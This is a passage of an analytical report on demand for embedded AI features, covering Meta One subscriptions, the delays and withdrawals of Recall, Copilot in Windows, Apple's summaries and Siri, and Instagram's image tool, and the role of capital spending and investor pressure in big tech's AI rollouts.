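In September 2026 Meta launched Meta One, a subscription that provides another test of demand. Its plans for AI users include Core at $7.99 a month and Premium at $19.99, according to TechRadar's *Can we work out a deal where you pay ME*. Subscribers can generate more images and videos and use Instagram's AI editing tools more often. The basic assistant remains free.

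Milwaukee Sun's *Meta rolls out paid AI subscriptions across its social apps* reported that Meta One had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials during its gradual introduction. That is a large number for a new service, but it combines paying users with people on trials and covers much more than AI. Bell (2026), in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*, describes plans from $2.99 to $499 a month, some of them for businesses and creators. Someone who buys one of those may want a larger audience and have no interest in Meta AI.

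Rojas (2026), in *Meta's subscription push lifts Instagram in-app purchase revenue 475 percent*, cites revenue estimates from the market research firms Appfigures and Apptopia for the week of 9 September. Purchases inside Instagram rose to an average of $1.2 million a day, from $209,000 over the previous eight weeks. Purchases inside Facebook rose 143% to $528,000 a day, bringing the total for the two apps to about $1.7 million a day.

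If all 15 million people had been paying the US price for Core, they would have brought in about $4 million a day. At $2.99 each, the total would have been about $1.5 million, much closer to what the two apps took in. This suggests that trials and cheap plans made up a large part of the 15 million. The calculation is crude because the estimates leave out payments made through WhatsApp or on the web, prices vary between countries, and launch weeks are rarely typical.

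Even if all 15 million had been paying for AI, they would have been equal to 1.5% of Meta AI's billion monthly users, compared with the 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users who pay. The comparison is rough because weekly users are generally more engaged than monthly ones. A low share also wouldn't show that people dislike Meta AI, since many may be happy with the free allowance. The number who subscribe to Core or Premium and renew after a few months would be better evidence, if Meta reports it separately from the plans for creators and businesses.

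## Why features are delayed or withdrawn

A company may delay, shrink or remove an AI feature because people didn't want it, or because it was insecure, made mistakes, broke a law or cost too much to run. People may well have wanted a feature that failed for one of these other reasons. Critics often take the change as proof that nobody wanted the feature, while the company usually says it listened to feedback, and both may be right.

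### How to read a reversal

A company can drop a feature's name, button or default setting and keep the function. Giret reported that Microsoft didn't use the "Copilot+" brand to market its latest Surface computers, but dropping a name doesn't stop people from using the features. Changing a default from on to off also leaves the function available. Users lose something only when the company removes the function itself, and they may then complain that they miss it.

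A company's own explanation for delaying or withdrawing a feature is useful, but some explanations are easier to give than others. Companies probably cite low use less often than they should, because admitting that hardly anyone used a new feature may worry investors, while saying they listened to users makes them sound responsive. A damaging admission, such as that a feature was insecure, is more credible.

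Whatever the company says, outsiders can look for other evidence. Each possible reason should leave different traces.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Security | Outside researchers find a flaw, and the company changes the part they criticised |
| Quality | People document errors, and the feature returns with fewer of them or with warnings |
| Law | The company holds the feature back only where a particular law applies |
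| Cost | The company limits heavy use or starts charging for it |
| Low use | Usage figures are poor, or few people object when the function disappears |

Whether and how a feature returns also helps explain why the company withdrew it. If it returns after the company has fixed the fault it named, the explanation was probably honest. If it returns unchanged, the company may just have waited for the criticism to die down. A feature that never returns is harder to interpret, since the fault may have been too expensive to fix, or few people may have asked for the feature again.

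A delay or withdrawal is evidence of weak demand only if it would have been less likely had demand been strong. Suppose a company would delay a feature with a serious security flaw 95% of the time, whether or not people wanted it. The delay would then leave a 50% estimate that demand is weak unchanged. But if the company would remove a button 60% of the time when people ignored it and only 20% of the time when they used it, removal would be three times as likely under weak demand, and the same estimate would rise to 75%.

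### Recall's long road to release

Microsoft announced Recall, a searchable record of screen snapshots, on 20 May 2024 as a selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* presented it as a solution to the common frustration of trying to find something one remembers seeing on the computer. Almost everyone has had this problem, but that doesn't mean many people would let a computer keep taking snapshots of their screen to solve it.

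Recall was due to reach customers on 18 June. By the start of that month, security researchers had found serious weaknesses in how it stored people's data. Willison (2024), in *1st June 2024*, explained that Recall gathered the text of everything that appeared on screen into one place, which gave malicious software a single, very valuable target. The first version left this data unencrypted, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*.

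Microsoft responded on 7 June with *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would stay off unless people turned it on during setup. They would have to identify themselves with a face, fingerprint or PIN through Windows Hello before they could search their snapshots. Microsoft also added encryption. Six days later it postponed the general release and said Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, its volunteer testers, "in the coming weeks".

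The testers waited more than five months for Recall. In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a redesign that kept the data encrypted in a protected part of the computer's memory and released only what a signed-in user asked for. Microsoft's security team had spent months trying to break it, and an outside firm had also tested it. Users would also be able to remove Recall completely. The first test version arrived on 22 November, and testers with AMD or Intel PCs got it on 6 December, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024).

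Microsoft began the general release of Recall on Copilot+ PCs on 25 April 2025, ten months after the original date. It still called the feature a preview, and scheduled the release in the European Economic Area for later that year.

### Security, trust and demand for Recall

Microsoft changed Recall's release date and default setting but kept the feature itself. It cited security and trust, and the other evidence supports this unusually well. Outside researchers had published the flaws before the delay, and Microsoft changed the parts they had criticised before bringing the feature back. Low use can't have been the reason, because no customer had Recall yet.

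Recall's delay is indirect evidence about demand, because trust affects what people want. Someone might like to search a record of what was on their screen last week, but not if a thief could search it too. Microsoft wrote that people have to trust Recall to get the full value out of it. The hostile reaction therefore suggests that fewer people would have wanted the first version than Microsoft had assumed, though it doesn't show how many would want a version they considered safe.

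Opt-in setup let Microsoft gauge demand for Recall by counting the people who turned it on, although some of them might have agreed without understanding it, as Which? has warned. A better measure would be how many of them still searched their snapshots three months later. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published either figure.

Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), published at the release, also cites a survey of 1,000 US consumers in which 69% felt overwhelmed by too much information and 76% used AI for help with hard tasks. Microsoft wrote that it was "meeting this demand", but these figures, like the one it cited for its photo tools, don't measure demand for a particular feature. Microsoft also said that people could find and reopen a PowerPoint presentation in up to 70% less time with Recall, based on a test it commissioned that compared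 Recall with searching by hand on a Windows 10 PC. The saving may be real, but its value depends on how often people lose a presentation.

The few independent impressions are mixed. Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out* reports that Recall could retrieve a document from a week earlier but "didn't add much" to Windows, partly because the reviewer already saved important web pages in another program. People with such habits may gain less from Recall than people who save nothing. PC Gamer's *Microsoft chickens out of rolling out Recall to all Copilot PCs* reports that its writer would never use Recall and had heard the same from everyone they asked outside the magazine, but acknowledges that this was a tiny sample.

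Recall could be popular among people whose PCs can run it and still have few users overall. The BL:UF cites a GeekWire estimate that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run it. If 30% of the people with a suitable PC turned it on, Recall would be active on less than 3% of Windows 11 PCs, and critics could call it a failure even though hardware was the main limit.

Security was still the main subject of debate in 2026. In April the researcher Alexander Hagenah, who had also found problems with the original version, published a tool that could extract Recall's data after the owner had signed in. Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* agreed, because Recall protected the data as the company had always described. However, The BL:UF reported that the University of Pennsylvania's security office told its administrators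 to disable Recall. If other employers did the same, use would fall even if no employee had rejected the feature.

The closest thing to evidence of weak demand comes from Windows Central's *You won*, in which unnamed sources said early in 2026 that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form. They apparently didn't say what it had failed to do. Few people may have turned it on, but Microsoft could also have been disappointed by the damage to its reputation or by the number of PCs Recall helped to sell. The sources added that the company wanted to develop the idea further, possibly under another name.

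In October, reporters found that Microsoft was testing Context Vault, an app that lets people save web pages, files and screenshots and search them with AI. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, found no evidence that it would replace Recall, and Microsoft had not announced it. Context Vault saves only what people choose to put in it. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reported that people would also have to install it from Microsoft's app store, but that first reactions were still mostly negative.

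If Microsoft releases Context Vault, installations and repeated use would be much better evidence of demand than anything available about Recall, but they would be evidence about a different product. Recall's main advantage is that it can find things users didn't think to save, so someone who gets tired of saving pages by hand in Context Vault might still have liked Recall.

### Copilot's retreat in Windows 11

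Users objected to Copilot in Windows 11 partly because they wanted Microsoft to prioritize other work, and security played little part in the dispute. In November 2025, Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system built around AI agents. Thousands of people replied, and Windows Central described the replies as overwhelmingly negative. According to ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows*, users asked why Microsoft was adding AI instead of improving speed and reliability. Someone who wants File Explorer to open faster might have nothing against Copilot once that is fixed.

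Windows Central's sources said that Microsoft then paused work on new Copilot buttons for built-in Windows apps and reviewed those already in Notepad and Paint. ITPro reported that planned AI features for File Explorer and the Settings app were also on hold. But Microsoft continued with less visible projects, including semantic search and AI tools for outside developers. If it had decided that Windows users didn't want AI at all, it would probably have cut back these projects too.

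In his letter of 20 March 2026, Davuluri promised to cut "unnecessary Copilot entry points" and gave user feedback as the reason. He wrote that his team had spent a great deal of time over several months analysing it. He also promised wider testing of new features before they reached volunteer testers. Microsoft did not say how many people had complained about Copilot or how many had used it.

The letter could be read in different ways. Windows Central's *Microsoft is putting an end to microslop on Windows 11* said that AI features in the four named programs would be "reduced or outright removed". Windows Latest's *Microsoft responds to Microslop criticism by scaling back Copilot in Windows 11* (2026) was more cautious, saying it was unclear whether Copilot would be removed from Notepad or only made less prominent.

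In Notepad, Microsoft removed the Copilot name and icon but kept the functions, relabelling them "Writing Tools". It also kept the Copilot functions in File Explorer, but removed the Copilot button from Snipping Tool and Photos.

These changes address complaints about clutter better than complaints about AI. Windows Latest noted that Notepad also contained promotions for Copilot and Microsoft 365, so some users may have objected mostly to advertising in a text editor. Others may have disliked the AI functions themselves, which a new label doesn't change.

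The change of label in Notepad could have been a useful experiment, because the functions stayed almost the same while their names changed. If use rose, the Copilot name had probably been putting people off, much as the term "artificial intelligence" did in several of the advertising experiments. If use fell, the icon may have been attracting people who would otherwise have overlooked the tools. Microsoft could have made the comparison more reliable by giving the new label to a random half of users first. For Snipping Tool, it could check how many of the people who used to press the button now take their screenshots to Copilot another way.

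Microsoft also made Copilot easier to avoid elsewhere. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it* reported in July that Office users were getting an option to hide a floating Copilot button, and that some organisations would be able to uninstall the Copilot app from Windows. According to ITPro, an administrator can do this only if the employee hasn't used the app in the past 28 days. This condition protects people who rely on Copilot, but it makes the number of removals a poor measure of opposition, because removals could include employees who never noticed the app and would exclude any who recently opened it once by accident.

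### The app that came back

While Microsoft was removing buttons, it was also preparing to resume automatic installation of its Microsoft 365 Copilot app. It had delayed the start from October to December 2025, then suspended the installations in March 2026. It resumed them in June.

The suspension came in the same month as Davuluri's letter, but the other evidence that they were part of one retreat is weak. In its November and June notices, Microsoft thanked administrators for their patience but gave no reason. When the installations resumed, they were still automatic unless an administrator opted out. If Microsoft had stopped because people objected to automatic installation, it would more likely have asked for their permission the second time. A technical problem or an unfinished version of the app would explain the pause at least as well.

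In its June notice, Microsoft advised administrators to tell staff about the installations in advance, to "avoid surprises and improve adoption". It evidently expected some surprise and wanted the installations to increase use.

Microsoft kept the policy's exemption for the EEA throughout. European law is a more plausible reason than low demand, although Microsoft doesn't mention it in the notice. Demand for Copilot among Office users is unlikely to be so much lower in Germany than in Switzerland, just outside the EEA, that it explains the exemption.

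### Switches for Teams meetings

In July 2026 Microsoft changed the AI controls in Teams meetings. Two news sites reported that a licensed meeting organiser could turn off Copilot, Facilitator (an AI agent that takes part in meetings) and Intelligent Recap (an AI summary afterwards), but they gave very different accounts of why. *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt* (Moore, 2026) described a major change of policy, while *Microsoft Teams just made it easier to shut down Copilot* (Endicott, 2026) described simpler controls.

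Endicott's account fits the change better because Microsoft didn't withdraw any of the three tools. Users may well have complained, but a company would also offer a clearer off switch if many people liked the tools and some meetings were confidential. In the randomised trial by Dillon and colleagues, workers used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program.

How often organisers turn off AI in meetings would be an imperfect measure of user demand. An organiser who turns it off for a meeting of 20 people decides for all of them, and may do so because the meeting covers something confidential, such as a salary. Comparing routine meetings would be more informative, because confidentiality is less of a concern in them.

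### Apple's summaries and Siri

Apple's case is a clearer example of a quality problem. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple Intelligence had summarised its notifications with a false headline about a murder suspect, which appeared under the BBC's name. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 but kept them for other notifications. It brought the news summaries back that September, letting users choose which kinds of app to include and warning them that a summary could change a headline's meaning.

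The false headlines and the narrow scope of the suspension both support Apple's explanation. If Apple had been responding to a general lack of interest in summaries, it would have had no reason to treat news differently from messages. The complaint came from a publisher concerned about its reputation for accuracy, so it is not evidence of whether phone owners found the summaries useful.

Apple also postponed a more capable version of Siri. In June 2024 it announced that Siri would be able to use information from a person's messages and apps, but in March 2025 it said this would take until the following year. Apple later said the work had not met its quality standard. As with Recall, the public had never used the feature, so low use could not have caused the delay.

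Some iPhone buyers sued Apple, arguing that it had sold them phones by advertising a Siri that didn't exist. Complaints about a delayed feature can be evidence of demand for it. This lawsuit is weak evidence because it offered a chance of compensation, and because CNET's surveys suggest that few people upgrade their phones for AI. But nobody seems to have complained on this scale about the wait for Recall.

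### Instagram's image tool

Meta paused its Instagram image tool in July 2026, after about a week. The objection Iowa Public Radio reported was to the tool's opt-out default. That objection does not show how many people would have turned the tool on if Meta had asked them.

A week is also too short to measure demand, because most early users of any new tool are just trying it out. Google Earth's AI feature, which lasted a day, provides even less evidence. Stan linked both withdrawals to a wider backlash and to European rules on labelling AI content, due to take effect on 2 August. The rules might have influenced Meta, but they apply to many AI tools that companies did not withdraw.

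What Meta does next will help explain why it paused the tool. Bringing it back as an opt-in feature would suggest that having it on by default was the main problem, and would let Meta count the people who wanted it. If Meta withdraws the tool permanently, that would suggest it had deeper objections or saw little in the first week that made the tool worth defending.

### Loud complaints and quiet failures

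The reversals that become news are a biased sample of all the AI features that disappoint users, because a company has most reason to act, and to say so, when complaints are public. The people who complain in public may be few. Windows has a billion users, so even 10,000 angry replies to Davuluri would be one for every 100,000 users. In Firefox, where complaints about AI were also loud, only 1% of users turned off all the AI features.

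Microsoft also listens most closely to people unlike its typical customer. Davuluri addressed his letter to volunteer testers, and had met a small group of them in Seattle the evening before. People who test unfinished versions of Windows generally know how to find Copilot without a button in Notepad. Users less confident with computers, who wouldn't have been at that meeting, might have discovered Copilot through the button.

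The number of complaints matters much less when the issue is security. Only a few researchers found the flaws in Recall, but those flaws would have affected everyone who used it. The findings would have been just as good a reason for delay if every Windows user had been eager to try Recall.

Features withdrawn without an announcement create the opposite problem. Suppose a company withdraws 36 AI features in a few years, 30 because hardly anyone used them and six because of public scandals. It announces all six withdrawals caused by scandals but only three of the 30 caused by low use. Someone who relied on announcements would see nine withdrawals and attribute a third of them to low use, when the true share is five in six.

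Companies may keep many unpopular AI features because most of the computing cost arises only when people use them. Popular features can cost more, which gives companies a reason to restrict them or charge for them. This may have influenced Microsoft's decision to remove free Copilot from Office apps. Whether a company keeps or withdraws a feature is therefore weak evidence of whether people want it.

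Researchers could reduce this bias toward well-known failures by looking for withdrawals themselves. If they saved the menus of 50 popular programs every month, they could list the AI functions that disappeared, including those removed without an announcement. They would still need the companies' usage figures to explain each case.

The table applies the same tests to each case. Its last column covers demand for the AI function itself, where "weak" or "none" means that the case gives little or no evidence either that users want the function or that they don't.

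| Case | What the company changed | Best-supported reason | Did it come back? | Evidence about demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2024 | Release date and default | Security | Yes, as opt-in, in April 2025 | Weak and indirect |
| Copilot in Notepad, 2026 | Name and icon | Complaints about Copilot's prominence | The function never left | None |
| Copilot in Snipping Tool and Photos, 2026 | Button | Complaints about Copilot's prominence | Not so far | Weak |
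| Automatic installation of the Copilot app, 2026 | Default, for about three months | Unknown | Yes, still automatic | None |
| AI in Teams meetings, 2026 | Clearer off switch for organisers | Simpler controls, perhaps after complaints | Nothing left | Weak |
| Apple's news summaries, 2025 | Function, for news and entertainment apps | Quality | Yes, with a warning | None |
| Apple's new Siri, 2025 | Release date | Quality | Postponed to 2026 | Weak, from buyers who complained |
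| Instagram's image tool, 2026 | Function | Objections to the default | Not by 1 August 2026 | Weak |

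## Whether capital spending and investors drive the rollout

Many critics believe that companies push AI features because they have spent so much on data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the full year total $720 billion to $740 billion.

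| Company | 2026 capex, January forecast | 2026 capex, October forecast | Third-quarter capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |

### What the money buys

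Most of this money pays for computing equipment and the buildings that house it. In July, Microsoft said that about two thirds of its quarterly capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the rest on long-lived ones such as data centres. Building a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs an estimated $25 billion to $30 billion, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in each of the three quarters to June 2026.

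The machines serve businesses that rent computing power through the cloud, AI laboratories, and the companies' own products. The companies don't publish a full breakdown, but some figures give a rough idea. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of its third-quarter capex, and its other businesses, including online shopping, accounted for the rest. In January, Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of signed contracts, which is roughly $280 billion. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing by May 2033, whether or not it uses it all.

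Meta has no cloud business of comparable size, so its apps, advertising and AI models have to earn back most of what it spends. This makes the suspicion about motives more plausible for Meta than for the other three.

### What executives tell investors

A company may want to show investors that people use what it has built. The best evidence for this motive comes from Microsoft's earnings calls. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley analyst Keith Weiss pointed out that Microsoft's shares were falling even though its earnings had grown 24%. He thought investors doubted that the capital spending would pay off. Hood and Nadella answered that investors should look beyond Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and count Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and other assistants as part of the return.

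Microsoft gave a similar answer in July. Its director of investor relations, Danielle Criste, told the Associated Press that "the increasing product usage we've seen" was one reason for confidence in the spending, according to a story carried by ABC News. In October 2025, Microsoft had told investors that 900 million people a month used AI features across its products, while 150 million used its Copilots. About 750 million people must have used some other AI feature but no Copilot. One would expect a company trying to justify its investment to report such a broad total, but a company that had launched the features for other reasons would also have been glad to report it.

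Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has presented an embedded feature in the same way. According to S&P Global, he said that customers who use Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Rufus may increase sales, but people who ask detailed questions about a kettle are probably already closer to buying one than people who are just browsing.

Bundling can also increase the growth that companies report to investors. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that revenue from its Microsoft 365 home plans had risen 29% in a year, while subscriptions had risen only 6%. Revenue per subscription was up by about 22% (1.29 ÷ 1.06), a year after Microsoft added Copilot to these plans worldwide and raised their prices. In July Hood warned that revenue growth would slow as the price rise dropped out of the annual comparison, and by October it had fallen to 17%, according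 to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. The price rise helped Microsoft's results whether or not subscribers wanted Copilot.

In these statements, Microsoft and Amazon use existing AI features to defend their spending, but the statements don't show that either company launched a feature for that purpose.

### Managers' targets, rivals and data

Pressure from investors could reach a product team through its targets. If a manager's bonus depends on how many people use Copilot, the manager has a reason to add a button to Notepad even if nobody asked for one. Executives rarely discuss bonuses on earnings calls, so internal plans and pay criteria would be better evidence. The Australian regulator alleges that Microsoft hid its Classic plan in order to increase Copilot uptake, but the court has not ruled on this, and it would show only that Microsoft wanted more uptake, not that managers had targets for it.

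Fear of rivals is easier to document. Meta's ban on competing assistants in WhatsApp is the clearest case, and investors can strengthen such fears. Microsoft's shares fell nearly 18% in the weeks after its January results, which Otto (2026) attributed partly to signs that AI might disrupt existing software businesses. Shareholders who worry that AI agents will replace Office have reason to want AI added to it quickly, even if few users have requested it. They would want this to protect Microsoft's existing revenue, even if the company owned no data centres.

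Companies may also deploy features to gather data, because people's requests and corrections can help improve AI models. That would make a feature valuable even if nobody paid for it. Microsoft's public statements suggest otherwise for Copilot at work. Nadella told analysts in July that businesses would reject AI suppliers who took their knowledge and gave nothing back, and he presented Microsoft's systems as a way to avoid this. This was a sales pitch, so it doesn't prove how Microsoft handles data. A better test is whether a company still provides a free consumer feature to people who refuse to let it train AI on their work.

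### A shortage of computing capacity

The companies say they have too few machines. If they had idle ones, a free AI feature would cost them little beyond electricity. S&P Global reported in March that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft could not meet all the demand from their customers and their own products. Herrera quoted Hood as saying in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." When Microsoft's engineers freed some capacity for Azure in the spring, the company sold it within the same quarter.

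Executives have an interest in saying that demand exceeds supply, but the sales figures support the claim. Azure's annual growth rose from 39% in the results published in January to 48% in October.

A free feature therefore uses capacity that the company could sell. Hood said in January that Microsoft allocates its new GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, first to meet the growing use and sales of Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to its researchers, and gives Azure the rest. She said that if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, it would have grown by over 40% instead of 39%.

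Her figure allows a rough estimate of the minimum cost. Azure's revenue grew 41% to just over $100 billion in the year to June 2026, so it was about $71 billion the year before, or $18 billion a quarter. Each extra percentage point of growth would have been worth about $180 million a quarter. Hood did not say how far above 40% growth would have gone, so the cost could be several times larger.

Investors might well have preferred the extra growth. Microsoft's shares fell more than 5% in after-hours trading that day, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026) attributed the fall to Azure's slower growth. A company that cared only about that day's share price would have given more GPUs to Azure and fewer to Copilot. Nadella said the allocation was meant to achieve the best long-term mix of customers. This looks more like a bet on future demand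 for Copilot than an attempt to use up spare machines. Microsoft was also responding to existing demand to the extent that it was supplying customers who had already paid, but Hood did not separate paid use from free use.

Despite the shortage, a company could still have spare capacity at times, because demand for computing varies during the day, and it could run free features mainly in quiet hours. Some features also run on the user's own device. In July Nadella described Windows PCs as a place for "unmetered intelligence", meaning AI work that doesn't add to data-centre costs. Neither a shortage nor a surplus of data centres explains why Microsoft would promote these features. A shortage in 2026 also doesn't show what Microsoft expected in 2023, when it began adding Copilot to its products.

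### The removal of free Copilot

In September 2025 Microsoft added Copilot Chat, its free assistant for business customers, to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. In March 2026 it announced that it would remove Copilot Chat from these programs for unlicensed users at large organisations. *Major M365 Copilot Changes Coming April 15* (Berry, 2026) reported that the change applied to customers with more than 2,000 Microsoft 365 seats. Their staff could still use free Copilot in Outlook and in a separate app, but would need a $30 licence to use Copilot in the other programs.

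Drexel University's *Copilot Chat change in Office Apps* confirms that the button disappeared at the university on 15 April. Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Changes on May 16, 2026* (2026) says that Microsoft postponed the change by a month, so some customers may have kept the feature until May. An administrator quoted in Barry's *Microsoft Pulls Free Copilot. Here's What Happens Next* had over 2,000 staff with licences and more than 50,000 without, so about 25 people stood to lose the feature for every one who kept it.

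Smaller customers kept free Copilot in their Office programs, but with "standard access", which meant it could become slow or unavailable at busy times. Paying users got priority. A company short of computing capacity would probably ration it this way, although the arrangement would also let Microsoft use spare capacity in quiet hours.

In a notice to large customers, copied by Pupuweb (2026), Microsoft said it was reserving the full version for paying users "to ensure a high-quality experience". Barry reported that analysts saw two more likely reasons, the cost of running the free version and pressure to increase revenue. Berry also suspected a drive to sell licences before Microsoft's financial year ended in June.

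The details support both reasons. Free users could still ask Copilot the same questions in the separate app, so Microsoft would save computing capacity only if the inconvenience made them ask less. If capacity had been the only concern, Microsoft could have limited everyone's requests, as it began to do in November. The 2,000-seat threshold makes more sense as a sales decision, since large organisations have bigger budgets. Microsoft could have had this sales motive even with spare capacity.

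The removal probably reduced both computing use and user numbers, so it is much harder to explain if Microsoft mainly wanted to fill its data centres or report as many users as possible. Ray Fleming, a consultant quoted by Barry, predicted that Microsoft would change its mind once it saw usage drop. Instead, the company added further limits in November.

New capacity doesn't seem to have changed the decision either. In April, Microsoft told investors that its large new data centre in Wisconsin had come online that month, six weeks early. A company trying to use up spare capacity would have had little reason to withdraw a free feature then. This is only one data centre, though, and Microsoft may already have promised its capacity to other customers.

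### How much of the spending Copilot could pay for

At the list price of $30 per seat per month, the 30 million Copilot seats reported in July would bring in $10.8 billion a year, or about 6% of the $170 billion that Microsoft expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. If every customer got a discount of 20% to 40%, the share would fall to between 4% and 5%. Even if all the estimated 464 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats had Copilot at full price, Copilot would bring in $167 billion a year, slightly less than the capital spending.

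Comparing one year's revenue with one year's capex makes Copilot's revenue look a little too small, because the equipment lasts longer than a year. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years and, since July 2026, the cost of its data centres over 25. If two thirds of the $170 billion went on servers and a third on buildings, the cost would be about $21 billion a year at first. Copilot's list-price revenue would cover about half of that, but it would also have to cover electricity, staff and the use of other companies' AI models. Each year's capex also adds to the annual cost, and Microsoft expects its capex to keep growing.

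The calculation leaves out GitHub Copilot, the home plans and the credits customers buy for AI agents, so it understates what Microsoft earns from embedded AI. Even so, Copilot in Office is too small to be the main reason for the spending. Azure's revenue grew by about $29 billion in the year to June 2026, nearly three times what all the Copilot seats would bring in at full price. Demand for cloud computing explains much better why Microsoft builds data centres, and Copilot is one of several products that then use them.

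This weakens the argument that Microsoft adds AI features to justify its capital spending, but doesn't refute it. Features that can repay only a small part of the cost are a poor financial justification. They could still help persuade investors, who may find an assistant in Word easier to picture than a long-term contract to rent processors.

The same calculation for Meta gives an even smaller share. If all 15 million Meta One subscriptions and trials had brought in $7.99 a month, that would be about $1.4 billion a year, or 1% of Meta's capex. Most of the return would have to come from advertising or products that don't yet earn much. Fitzgerald quotes Meta describing its Muse AI as "very compute-intensive to run" and predicting a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency within a year. Meta expects this to make Muse profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". The company is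 therefore spending ahead of revenue, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is deploying features ahead of demand, since people may use a free assistant heavily without ever paying for it.

### How share prices responded

In 2026, share prices often fell as companies' capital spending rose, so investors were not simply rewarding companies for spending on AI. The investment manager Jason Lemire said in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) that investors used to welcome higher capital spending but now prefer less of it.

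Microsoft was an exception in July, when its shares had their biggest one-day gain since 2008, adding about $480 billion to its market value, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's shares fell the same day, according to American Companies' *Microsoft and Meta Results Send Stocks Opposite Directions*. The worst reaction of the autumn was to Alphabet, which lost more than $500 billion in market value, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026).

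| Results | Cloud growth over a year | Share price afterwards | Source for the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January | 39% (Azure) | Down nearly 18% by 20 February | Otto |
| Alphabet, July | 82% | Down 7% that week | PYMNTS |
| Microsoft, July | 43% (Azure) | Up more than 15% the next day | American Companies |
| Meta, July | – | Down over 9% the next day | American Companies |
| Alphabet, October | 103% | Down over 12% | ServerNews |
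| Microsoft, October | 48% (Azure) | Up about 2.5% in after-hours trading | Herrera |

Cloud growth alone doesn't explain these reactions, because Alphabet's cloud business grew about twice as fast as Azure and Alphabet's shares still fell. In July Alphabet raised its capex forecast and reported negative free cash flow, which means it spent more on operations and capex than it took in. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* that the revenue and profit Alphabet announced in October were both lower than analysts had forecast. Share prices respond mainly to the difference between results and expectations, so they can fall even when results are good.

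Meta's fall in July also had several possible causes. *The AI trade split Big Tech in half* (Tolomia, 2026) reported a weak revenue forecast and a 91% drop in free cash flow. In October Meta's revenue was up 26%, but legal settlements and AI spending both reduced its profit (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Neither reaction shows what investors thought of AI features in WhatsApp or Instagram.

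Copilot's effect on Microsoft's share price is equally hard to find. The shares fell in January, when Microsoft gave its first seat total. They rose in July, when the total had doubled, and rose slightly in October, when the company gave no total. Each announcement also included news about Azure, profit and capital spending, any of which could have mattered more.

The July results also included an accounting change. Microsoft decided to spread the cost of its buildings over 25 years instead of 15, so fewer of its future data-centre leases will count as capex. This lowered its 2026 forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion, although Hood said its investment plans had not otherwise changed. Fortune wrote that the change would make the headline figures "more palatable", so it might have contributed to the rise. The change makes little difference to the calculation for Copilot, whose seats would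 bring in just under 6% of the earlier $190 billion forecast.

If Lemire is right that investors once welcomed higher capex, the pressure on companies has reversed. While investors rewarded ambition, a company had a reason to offer free AI features to as many people as possible. Investors who want cash give it a reason to charge for those features or withdraw them, as Microsoft did in April. Investor pressure could therefore explain both the rollout of free Copilot and its removal, so it doesn't explain much by itself. A useful version of the argument would have to predict which features a company will give away and when.

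### Circular financing and cloud growth

Sceptics doubt that demand for AI computing is as strong as cloud sales suggest, partly because of circular financing. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all renting that company's machines, the cloud company can report $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells computing to both. In the quarter to June, it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic.

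The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that these financial links made trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025.

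The companies also have less spare cash. Fitzgerald calculated that the combined 12-month free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had fallen 70% in a year, to $62 billion. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments. A company with large debts and commitments may be less willing to cover the cost of running features, and may have more reason to charge customers for them.

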